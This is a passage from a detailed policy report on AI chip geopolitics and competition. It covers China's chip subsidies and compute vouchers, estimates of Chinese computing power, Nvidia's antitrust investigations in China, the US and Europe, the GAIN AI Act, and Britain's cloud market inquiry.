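These rules guarantee customers for Huawei and smaller designers such as Cambricon and Biren. Beijing's city government also proposed subsidies in 2024 for companies that bought Chinese-made GPUs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Cheap power matters because Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting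 more of them. Its 384-chip system uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

However, subsidies cannot provide factories quickly. The November 2026 US rule also made it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Biren, Iluvatar and Enflame responded that they were working with Chinese suppliers. But an analyst quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) warned that even companies with plenty of orders might struggle to secure manufacturing capacity.

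### The H20 questioning and the Mellanox case

China has also pressured Nvidia directly. On 31 July 2025, soon after the US government decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator published no technical evidence and does not appear to have announced a finding by December 2026, but the questioning gave Chinese companies a reason to avoid the H20.

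The competition case concerns Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, for about $7 billion. Mellanox's technology lets thousands of chips work together, so the purchase made Nvidia a supplier of whole AI clusters. China's State Administration for Market Regulation approved the deal on seven conditions and kept two confidential. The five public ones cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026). Without such conditions, Nvidia could have refused to sell Mellanox equipment to customers who didn't buy its GPUs, or made the equipment work badly with rival chips.

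The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its chip controls. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law and the conditions, but did not specify how. The finding may concern Nvidia's promise to keep supplying Chinese customers, which US export controls have since prevented it from fully keeping. If so, China could punish Nvidia for obeying American law. Chinese competition law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's annual sales.

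The White House announced in November 2025 that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. The regulator does not appear to have published a final decision on Nvidia since. On 2 December 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, alleged that Nvidia had also agreed not to move certain critical technology to the United States to get the deal approved. Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the confidential conditions, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026).

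### Compute vouchers

Smaller Chinese developers rarely buy advanced chips. Many cities help them rent computing power instead, with compute vouchers that cover part of the cost. A voucher is typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025). Some local governments cover as much as 80% of the rent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*.

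Shenzhen's scheme works as follows. A company gets a voucher from the city, rents chips to train a model, and uses the voucher to pay part of the bill. The cloud provider then redeems it. A 2026 application guide from the city's innovation bureau, 深圳市科技创新局, sets three limits for a start-up:

support = the smallest of 60% of the final bill, the value of its vouchers, and 10 million yuan

Suppose a start-up has a computing bill of 5 million yuan (about $740,000) and enough vouchers. The city pays 3 million yuan and the start-up 2 million. At an illustrative price of 15 yuan per chip-hour, the start-up gets 128 chips for about 108 days. Its own 2 million yuan would have paid for only 43 days.

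An older company in Shenzhen gets at most 50%. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a business district also known as E-Town, pays up to 30%, but its cap is higher, at 20 million yuan a year. The table's figures are for a bill made up entirely of chip rental.

| Rental bill | Shenzhen start-up | Older Shenzhen company | Company in E-Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million yuan | 3 million | 2.5 million | 1.5 million |
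| 20 million yuan | 10 million | 10 million | 6 million |
| 70 million yuan | 10 million | 10 million | 20 million |

Shenzhen's scheme is much better for a small company, and not only because of the higher percentage. In E-Town, a company must pay the whole sum up front and show proof of payment before it can claim. E-Town also issues only 100 million yuan of vouchers a year, according to its application guide (北京经济技术开发区, *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*). Five companies claiming the maximum would use up the budget. Beijing's citywide scheme has four categories, one of which requires contracts worth at least 20 million yuan (北京市经济和信息化局, *算力券政策申报说明*) and so rules out most small companies.

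All these schemes require the cloud provider to be independent of the customer. Otherwise, a company could rent chips from its own subsidiary at an inflated price and collect the subsidy. Jiangxi province can also recover money from applicants who submit false documents, under rules its planning commission brought into force in August (江西省发展改革委, 2026).

Vouchers help less when chips are scarce. In 2024, an analyst quoted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups* said they lowered the cost barrier but did nothing about scarcity. If the number of chips for rent is fixed and every start-up has more to spend, some of the subsidy will go to cloud providers through higher prices. The caps also keep projects fairly small. A Shenzhen start-up can get 60% of its bill covered only if the bill is no more than 16.7 million yuan, which at the same price would buy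 about 40% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3.

### Pooling scattered data centres

China is short of good chips, but some of its data centres have spare capacity. Local governments and companies built many of them far from customers or equipped them with chips that were hard to use. The draft national plan would link such sites into a single network by 2028, run mostly by the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom.

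Data centres can list their spare chips on a shared platform, which sends each customer's job to a suitable site. Shanghai already has a city platform of this kind, and cloud providers can apply through it for vouchers on their customers' behalf, according to *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), a notice from the city's economic commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会).

*智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), by the state research institute CAICT, identifies three obstacles to pooling computing power: different kinds of chips at different sites, slow networks between sites, and difficulty matching supply with demand. A program written for Nvidia chips needs changes before it can run on Huawei's. Slow networks make ten data centres with 500 idle chips each much less useful for large training runs than one with 5,000. Pooling is better suited to running finished models or adapting small ones, which is what many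 voucher holders want to do.

### How much computing power Chinese factories produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Measured by total processing performance, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei's is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

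Epoch AI made this estimate by counting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is harder for Huawei to get than processors. About 750,000 of the chips use slower memory, 430,000 rely mostly on a stockpile of foreign HBM from before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 use smuggled HBM. The stockpile will probably run out in 2026.

This explains why some forecasts based on factory capacity are much higher. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that China's advanced factories could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if they made nothing else, but those dies are of little use without memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues for keeping the controls and assumes that Huawei will make 2 million chips in 2026, more than Epoch AI estimates. Even so, it finds that Huawei's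 chips would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

The gap will probably last for years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1% of Nvidia's computing power in 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models, the figure is 3.2%. Even under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would reach only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

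### How much China has in total

China's developers also use imported, smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up all four sources, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
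| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figures in the first and third rows are based largely on company accounts and sales data. ChinaTalk estimated the other two by running simulations that drew repeatedly from ranges of plausible values. It raised its median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of the Super Micro charges alone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher central estimate of 660,000 smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

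A second ChinaTalk article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their known work and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two researchers compared numbers only after they had finished, but they acknowledge that their errors may have cancelled out. A reader pointed to an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's first three rows.

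ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. The five largest American hyperscalers own over 70%, or about 14 million, which is five times as much as China can use. Some of the hyperscalers' chips may appear in both totals, because Chinese companies rent from American providers.

### Do the controls hold China back or speed up its chip industry?

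Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that the controls hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

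The lag of Chinese models is weaker evidence of the controls' effect, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. That is short for developers with so much less compute, who may have limited the lag through better algorithms or by learning from the outputs of American models.

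Supporters of the other view point to Huawei's sales. The investment firm Bernstein projects that in 2026 Huawei will have about half of China's AI chip market and Nvidia will have 8%, down from 39% in 2024, according to Park's *The Great Decoupling*. After the November rule on renting chips abroad, leading developers indicated they would switch faster to chips from Huawei and Alibaba, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026).

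But market share can rise during a shortage. If Nvidia supplied 60 units of computing power and Chinese makers 40, Nvidia's exit would raise the Chinese makers' share from 40% to 100%. Even if they then increased their output to 50 units, China's developers would have only half as much new computing power as before.

The two views are compatible, because controls could slow developers this decade while helping chip makers in the next. The Chinese government's push for domestic chips doesn't seem to depend much on American decisions, since officials were drafting the 80% requirement five months after the United States opened the way to H200 sales. Developers' choice of chips seems to depend more on the controls, and that choice matters because engineers improve Huawei's software by using it.

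Letting companies choose their chips freely would provide better evidence. If China lifted its limits on H200s while American licences were available, and developers still trained their best models on Huawei chips, substitution would be well advanced. Researchers could also track how much of each new model's training ran on Chinese chips, and whether chip rental prices were rising faster in China than elsewhere, which would suggest a shortage.

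The November rule will provide another test of whether Chinese developers depended on foreign chips, because it restricts the largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate. If they fall further behind in 2027, that would support the view that they did. If they keep pace, the reason could be Huawei's chips, better algorithms or more smuggling, and only data on the chips they used would show which.

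## The antitrust investigations of Nvidia

China's competition case against Nvidia concerns promises the company made to get one merger approved. The US Justice Department is investigating a wider range of conduct, including how Nvidia allocates scarce chips and which companies it buys or finances. Export controls determine which countries can have Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia chooses which permitted customers to supply first and on what terms.

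The investigation began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. It covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and its sales practices, including whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The Justice Department does not appear to have filed a case by early December 2026. Such investigations often last for years and need not end in a lawsuit, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. The department's inquiries into Megaspeed and Super Micro are separate, and there was no sign in November that it planned criminal charges against Nvidia, according to Semafor's reporting in DoNews' *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (2026). When the antitrust investigation was first reported in 2024, Nvidia replied that it "wins on merit" and that customers could choose whatever suited them best.

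The Trump administration has a financial interest in Nvidia's sales because it collects 25% of the value of H200s bound for China. On 12 November 2026, senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. 鲍 found no indication that Trump was personally involved in the antitrust investigation.

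### Who gets scarce chips, and what else they have to buy

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, told analysts in September 2024 that he and Elon Musk had begged Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, over dinner to sell them more chips. Huang had told investors that February that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to data centres that weren't ready. That policy is sensible, but outsiders can't easily check whether Nvidia follows it.

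Nvidia allegedly uses its allocation of chips to discourage customers from dealing with rivals. Jonathan Ross, the founder of the chip start-up Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that customers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia found out they were talking to a competitor. Ross was selling a competing chip at the time and now works for Nvidia.

Justice Department officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered larger allotments to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍. Competition lawyers call this tying, in which a company with power over one product makes buyers take another. Nvidia openly sells chips and networking together in complete racks. Selling a package is usually legal, so the dispute is about whether customers could buy the chips separately.

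An invented example shows why a tie would be effective in a shortage. A neocloud wants 8,000 chips, each of which will earn it $5,000 a year for four years before networking costs. Nvidia offers 4,000 chips, or all 8,000 if the neocloud also buys $40 million of Nvidia's networking equipment. The larger order earns $160 million, or $120 million after paying for the equipment. The smaller order earns only $80 million even if a rival supplies the networking for free, so the rival could not win this order with any discount on networking.

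Officials could check whether Nvidia tied chip supply to purchases of its other equipment by comparing the chip allotments of similar customers who did and did not buy that equipment. Nvidia might answer that customers with its complete systems were ready to install chips sooner. Emails and sales records showing what its staff told customers would be stronger evidence.

### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

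Most AI developers write their programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which is free and works with several kinds of chip. The framework calls small programs, known as kernels, that do the arithmetic on a particular chip. Engineers write the kernels for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia launched in 2006 and gives away. Nearly twenty years of libraries, tutorials and bug fixes have built up around it.

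A developer who uses only common operations may need to change little to run a program on an AMD chip. A developer who has written custom kernels to save memory or speed up training has to rewrite them, check that the results still match, and find out why some parts run slower. Nvidia's licence also forbids reverse engineering the output of its CUDA tools to translate it for other companies' chips.

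Weak software can cancel out an advantage in hardware. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis compared AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 on the multiplications that dominate AI work. AMD's chip had a rated speed of 1,307 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 32% above the H100's. In the test, it reached about 620 trillion and the H100 about 720 trillion, so AMD's chip was 14% slower. AMD has since improved its software, so these figures don't show how today's chips compare.

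All of this is well documented, but none of it is illegal in itself, because a company may make good software that works only on its own products. A competition authority would have to show that Nvidia went further, for example by using the licence to block a translation tool that customers wanted.

### Booking factories ahead of rivals

Nvidia reported supply-related commitments of $50.3 billion at the end of October 2025. Commitments this large encourage manufacturers to expand, but they also leave less supply for companies that order later. Morgan Stanley estimated in July 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026, compared with 15% for Broadcom and 11% for AMD.

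Even a start-up with an excellent chip design could wait a long time for packaging and memory, and it would struggle to promise suppliers billions of dollars in advance. Nvidia's advance bookings of packaging and memory would raise a competition problem if it reserved the capacity mainly to keep it from rivals. There is no public evidence of that, and the company has been selling nearly everything it can make.

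### Financing the companies that buy the chips

Nvidia invests in many of its customers, including the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and several neoclouds. In January 2026 it bought $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave, at $87.20 each, to help the company build data centres faster.

Such an investment can pay for several times its own value in equipment. Suppose that CoreWeave borrows $3 for every $1 that Nvidia puts in:

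- Nvidia's investment: $2 billion
- loans: $6 billion
- total to spend on data centres: $8 billion
- share spent on Nvidia's products, at 60%: $4.8 billion

The loan ratio is an assumption. The 60% figure is roughly in line with Huang's statement in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia would make a gross profit of $3.6 billion on the sales and still own the shares.

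This makes the deal look better for Nvidia than it is, because in a shortage Nvidia could have sold the same chips to another buyer. While chips are scarce, the investment mostly changes who gets them. If demand weakened, the investment would start to add to Nvidia's sales, but Nvidia would then be at risk both as CoreWeave's supplier and as its shareholder.

An earlier agreement reassures lenders in a different way, by guaranteeing a buyer for unsold capacity, which can let banks lend to CoreWeave at lower interest rates. Under the order, which CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 and which is worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia must until April 2032 buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. For example, if CoreWeave had $1 billion of capacity under this arrangement in a given year and customers rented 80% of it, Nvidia would pay for the remaining $200 million.

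Nvidia is arguably creating competitors to the hyperscalers, since a start-up that wants GPUs can now approach more companies than it could in 2022. Nvidia also benefits, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own chips and would have more power over it if they were its only large customers. But neoclouds don't always sell to smaller developers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's IPO prospectus.

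The money can also be read as tying neoclouds to Nvidia. CoreWeave said in its prospectus that all the GPUs in its data centres came from Nvidia, and the January 2026 agreement included plans to adopt several more generations of Nvidia's products. Nvidia can also set conditions for neoclouds. According to Faisal, it announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tracking software, which had been optional.

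Investment by Nvidia doesn't always keep a neocloud from buying chips elsewhere. Crusoe, which counts Nvidia among its investors, announced in June 2025 that it would buy about $400 million of AMD chips. A more revealing test would be whether neoclouds that buy AMD's chips then wait longer for Nvidia's, which only Nvidia's records could show.

### The Groq licence

Groq designed chips to run trained models very quickly. The chips kept a model's parameters in memory on the processor itself, so they needed neither high-bandwidth memory nor the advanced packaging capacity that Nvidia had reserved. Groq was an unusual rival because it could expand without waiting for the same supplies as Nvidia.

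In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including Ross. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion, while Stan puts it at $20 billion. Groq remained a separate company. The Justice Department opened an inquiry into the deal soon afterwards and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

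The form of the deal matters because American law requires companies to report large acquisitions (those above $126.4 million in 2025) and wait, normally for 30 days, before completing them. Officials use that time to decide whether to investigate further. The requirement applies to purchases of shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, because the buyer gains something that nobody else may use. A non-exclusive licence generally doesn't, and neither does hiring people.

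Under an anti-avoidance rule, however, officials can disregard a deal's structure and look at its substance if the companies chose that structure to avoid the duty to report. Investigators would therefore want to know why Nvidia paid so much for technology that Groq remained free to license to others, and how many of Groq's engineers left with Ross. Axios reported that about 90% of the staff were expected to move.

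In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Stanciuc (2026) thinks a case would be hard to prove, because merger law usually depends on whether control of a company has changed hands. Nvidia can say that the licence is non-exclusive, that Groq still exists and that engineers are free to change jobs. Stanciuc notes that all of this can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it once did. In a statement to reporters, Nvidia defended the deal's outcome without explaining its structure, saying the deal showed the American system "working as designed to promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs, and benefit consumers".

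The likely penalty is small. Stanciuc reports that officials could seek fines but probably wouldn't force Nvidia to undo the deal. The maximum fine in 2025 for failing to report a merger was $53,088 a day, or $19.4 million for a full year, which is about 0.1% of the lower reported price. If a fine is the worst penalty, other large companies have little reason to avoid the same structure when they want a promising rival's technology and staff.

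### The Hugging Face purchase

Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing open-weight models. It hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and its users include over 18 million developers and 200,000 companies, according to 方's *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (2026). Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy the company in a deal worth $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

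Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is an ordinary acquisition, so it needs regulatory approval before it can close. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department is investigating whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", in the words of Reuters as quoted by Stan, and whether Nvidia could use the platform to harm rivals. La República's *El Departamento de Justicia investiga el acuerdo de Nvidia con Hugging Face* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Spanish, also describes concern about excessive control over how models reach users. By 29 October, the department had not publicly issued a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review.

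Owning Hugging Face could give Nvidia an advantage even if it didn't remove anyone's models. Hugging Face also maintains widely used software for loading and running models, including versions for AMD, Google and Amazon chips. Under Nvidia's ownership, those versions could receive fixes later than the Nvidia version, or the website could suggest Nvidia hardware by default. Nvidia would also see early which models were becoming popular. Small developers who accept the default settings would be the most likely to end up using Nvidia's chips.

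On the other hand, anyone can copy open-weight models to another website, so AMD's users could move if Hugging Face treated them badly, though they would leave behind the discussions, links and tools that make the site useful. Nvidia also has a reason to keep the platform popular, because it sells more chips when more people run open models.

Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to work with other cloud providers and chip makers, and that customers of Nvidia's computing systems won't have to use the platform. According to 方, Nvidia presents the purchase as support for an open alternative to closed developers such as OpenAI. The Justice Department could accept such promises in a binding settlement, but somebody would have to monitor them. Equal treatment of rival chips is difficult to monitor, because one version of a program can be slower or arrive later for legitimate technical reasons.

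The department has also examined Nvidia's smaller purchases of two software companies, Run:ai and SchedMD, according to 鲍. Run:ai helps customers share AI chips efficiently among many jobs. SchedMD maintains the open-source program that schedules work on many of the world's supercomputers, and Nvidia has promised to keep it open. Together with Hugging Face, these acquisitions would give Nvidia influence over where developers find models, how data centres schedule them and which chips they run on.

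### Investigations in Europe

French competition officials searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. In a June 2024 study of generative AI, the French authority expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in neoclouds such as CoreWeave. The authority's investigation of Nvidia was still open in October 2026, according to Stan. France can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

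The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions in December 2024. It found that Nvidia probably held a dominant position in GPUs for data centres, but that customers had alternatives to Run:ai's software and Nvidia would have little incentive to make it work badly with other chips. If the Commission reviews the Hugging Face purchase, it may find it harder to reach the same conclusion because that platform is so widely used.

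### Rival chips, and who can switch to them

The largest AI developers already use several kinds of chip. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and it also trains models on Amazon's Trainium. OpenAI agreed the same month to buy AMD chips that would draw up to 6 gigawatts. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as the project progressed, so Nvidia isn't the only chip maker that offers its customers financial incentives.

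These deals are good evidence that Nvidia faces competition for its biggest customers, who can afford teams of engineers to adapt their software. Smaller developers have to weigh the savings from switching against the cost of adapting theirs. Suppose a start-up rents 64 Nvidia chips at $3 an hour each all year, which costs about $1.7 million, and could save 30% with a rival's chips. Two engineers on $300,000 a year would need six months to adapt its software.

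- Cost of switching: $300,000
- Saving: about $505,000 a year
- Time to recover the cost: about seven months

The conversion might be worthwhile if the engineers had nothing more urgent to do. A start-up with eight chips would save only $63,000 a year and need almost five years to recover the same cost. A company with 100,000 chips would save nearly $800 million a year. AI coding tools should make such conversions cheaper, which would help small developers most.

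Switching is much easier for a company that only runs finished models than for a research group testing a new way to train them. Popular open-source programs for serving models already support AMD chips and TPUs, so the company may never have to work with kernels.

The choice of chip can also limit the choice of cloud provider. Nearly every provider rents out Nvidia's chips, so a customer can take the same software from one provider to another. Trainium chips are available only from Amazon, and most users of TPU chips still rent them from Google. AMD's chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's that a small developer can rent from several independent providers.

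Smaller developers may benefit from rival chips even if they don't use them. If Anthropic moves work to TPUs, it needs fewer GPUs from Nvidia, and Nvidia has more reason to keep its prices down. The benefit is limited as long as all these chips need the same factories and memory suppliers.

### The GAIN AI Act

Competition law can take years to change how a company allocates its chips. The GAIN AI Act, a failed 2025 bill, would have directly changed one part of that allocation by putting American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it as a standalone bill in November 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act*, 2025).

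Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales* explains that, under the Senate's version, a company applying for an export licence would have to show that it had filled all its American orders. According to Executive Gov, the priority applied mainly to sales to arms-embargoed countries, including China, and exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Buyers in countries such as France or Indonesia would not have had to wait behind American buyers.

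The Senate included the Act in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but the House did not, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it, Faisal reports. Lawmakers added three chip measures to the new defence bill that month, but not the Act.

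The January 2026 rule on chips for China includes part of the idea. The Office of Senator Jim Banks says it incorporates the Act's core principles, but BIS can change the rule without Congress.

### Do exports cause a shortage at home?

The Act's sponsors, quoted in Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, said it would stop small businesses and start-ups from having to wait behind China's technology giants. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that argued for the bill in MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, pointed out that in late 2024 customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. Nvidia replied in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would solve "a problem that does not exist".

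The long wait for Blackwell proves that chips were scarce, but not that exports to China caused the shortage. Nvidia wasn't allowed to sell Blackwell in China. The H20s it sold there could have delayed American orders only if they used factory space, packaging or memory that Blackwell also needed.

Khawam estimates that the January rule would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents to go to China. If Nvidia supplied them all in 2026, they would represent about 4% of the computing power Epoch AI expects the company to produce that year. They would use a larger share of scarce parts. An H200 has about half the memory of the most advanced Blackwell chips, so 900,000 of them would use as much memory as roughly 440,000 Blackwells, a number equal to about 7% of all the AI chips Nvidia is expected to make.

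A loss of 4% to 7% would lengthen the queue somewhat if all those chips went to China. But reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August totaled about 20,000 chips, less than 0.1% of Nvidia's expected output measured by computing power. That is too few to explain why American customers are waiting.

The Act also did not specify which American customers should come first. A chip maker could have filled a hyperscaler's order for 100,000 chips before a start-up's order for 64 and still complied. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft supported the Act. Both would have been well placed to buy chips not sold to China.

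## Competition inquiries into cloud providers

Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the GAIN AI Act as buyers of chips, are the main subjects of competition inquiries into cloud services in Britain and the European Union. These inquiries cover cloud computing in general, including storage, databases and ordinary processors, so their findings apply only partly to developers who rent AI chips. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has studied what the largest cloud providers receive in return for investing in AI developers.

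### Britain's market investigation

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, referred the cloud market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in October 2023. The CMA had to decide whether competition was working well and, if not, what to do about it. A four-member group led the inquiry and published its decision in July 2025, four days before the extended deadline, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*.

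The group compared providers' shares of spending, their capacity and how many new customers they were winning. It also compared their profits with their cost of capital, which is the return that investors require. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) distinguishes raw computing, such as processors and storage, from the platforms that customers use to build and run software. To protect confidential data, it gives each provider's 2024 share as a range:

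| Provider | Raw computing | Software platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. High profits normally attract new competitors, but a newcomer to this market would have to spend heavily on data centres and could not recover most of the money if it failed. The CMA concluded that both companies had significant market power and would probably keep it.

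British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. If prices were 5% higher than in a competitive market, customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) offered this sum as an illustration and did not estimate the actual overcharge. It found that some prices had risen in recent years and others had fallen.

The CMA also considered whether AI was changing the market, as some providers had argued. It concluded that renting out AI chips had little effect on competition in the rest of the cloud market, because customers cannot replace ordinary servers with AI chips and only a few, mainly model developers, rented them. The decision is therefore much more useful for understanding the market in which a bank or hospital buys cloud services than for judging whether a start-up pays too much for an H100.

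### Why customers rarely switch

Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year. This could mean that customers are satisfied, so the CMA also examined what switching would involve and found two main obstacles.

One obstacle to switching providers is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. These fees most affect smaller customers and those who store a lot of data relative to what they spend. The other obstacle is that each provider's databases, security settings and programming interfaces work differently, so a customer who leaves may have to rewrite software and retrain staff.

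A customer can also use several clouds at once, which the industry calls multi-cloud. Large customers do this more often than small ones but still tend to spend most of their cloud budget with one provider.

### Microsoft's software licences

Many organisations run Microsoft software, such as Windows Server or the database SQL Server, on rented machines. Amazon and Google have to buy licences from Microsoft to offer some of these products. The CMA found that the two companies sometimes paid more for the software than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers.

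If Microsoft sold a licence to its own cloud customers for £100 a month and charged Amazon £120 for the same product, Amazon would have to charge £20 less than Microsoft for computing to match its total price. Microsoft also withholds some products from its rivals, and in most cases does not let customers use licences they already own on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

The CMA concluded that these practices weakened Microsoft's two strongest competitors. The practices probably matter more to an established business that wants to add AI to software it already runs on Windows than to a company training AI models, because AI clusters mostly run Linux, a free operating system.

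### Voluntary changes in Britain

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services. A 2024 law lets the CMA impose tailored rules on a company with this status. Microsoft responded that the market had "never been so dynamic and competitive", and Amazon called the proposal unwarranted.

The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to open those investigations yet. Its chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision. The board accepted voluntary changes instead, which the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists in detail:

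- Customers who switch can move their data out free of charge for 180 days. Amazon had previously allowed 90 days and Microsoft 60.
- Customers can use the free period even if they move only one service.
- Customers who keep using several clouds pay no more for moving data between them than it costs the provider.
- Amazon and Microsoft will connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

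Both companies also promised to write the fee rules into British customers' contracts, so a customer could enforce them even though the CMA cannot. Their promises on technical compatibility are looser. Direct connections begin with the three largest providers, and smaller providers have to ask for them.

Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, called the board's decision sensible, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. But Mark Boost, chief executive of the small British cloud provider Civo, argued in IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements would have no real impact. The March changes did not address smaller providers' complaint, reported in Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*, that some public contracts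 were not fairly open to competition.

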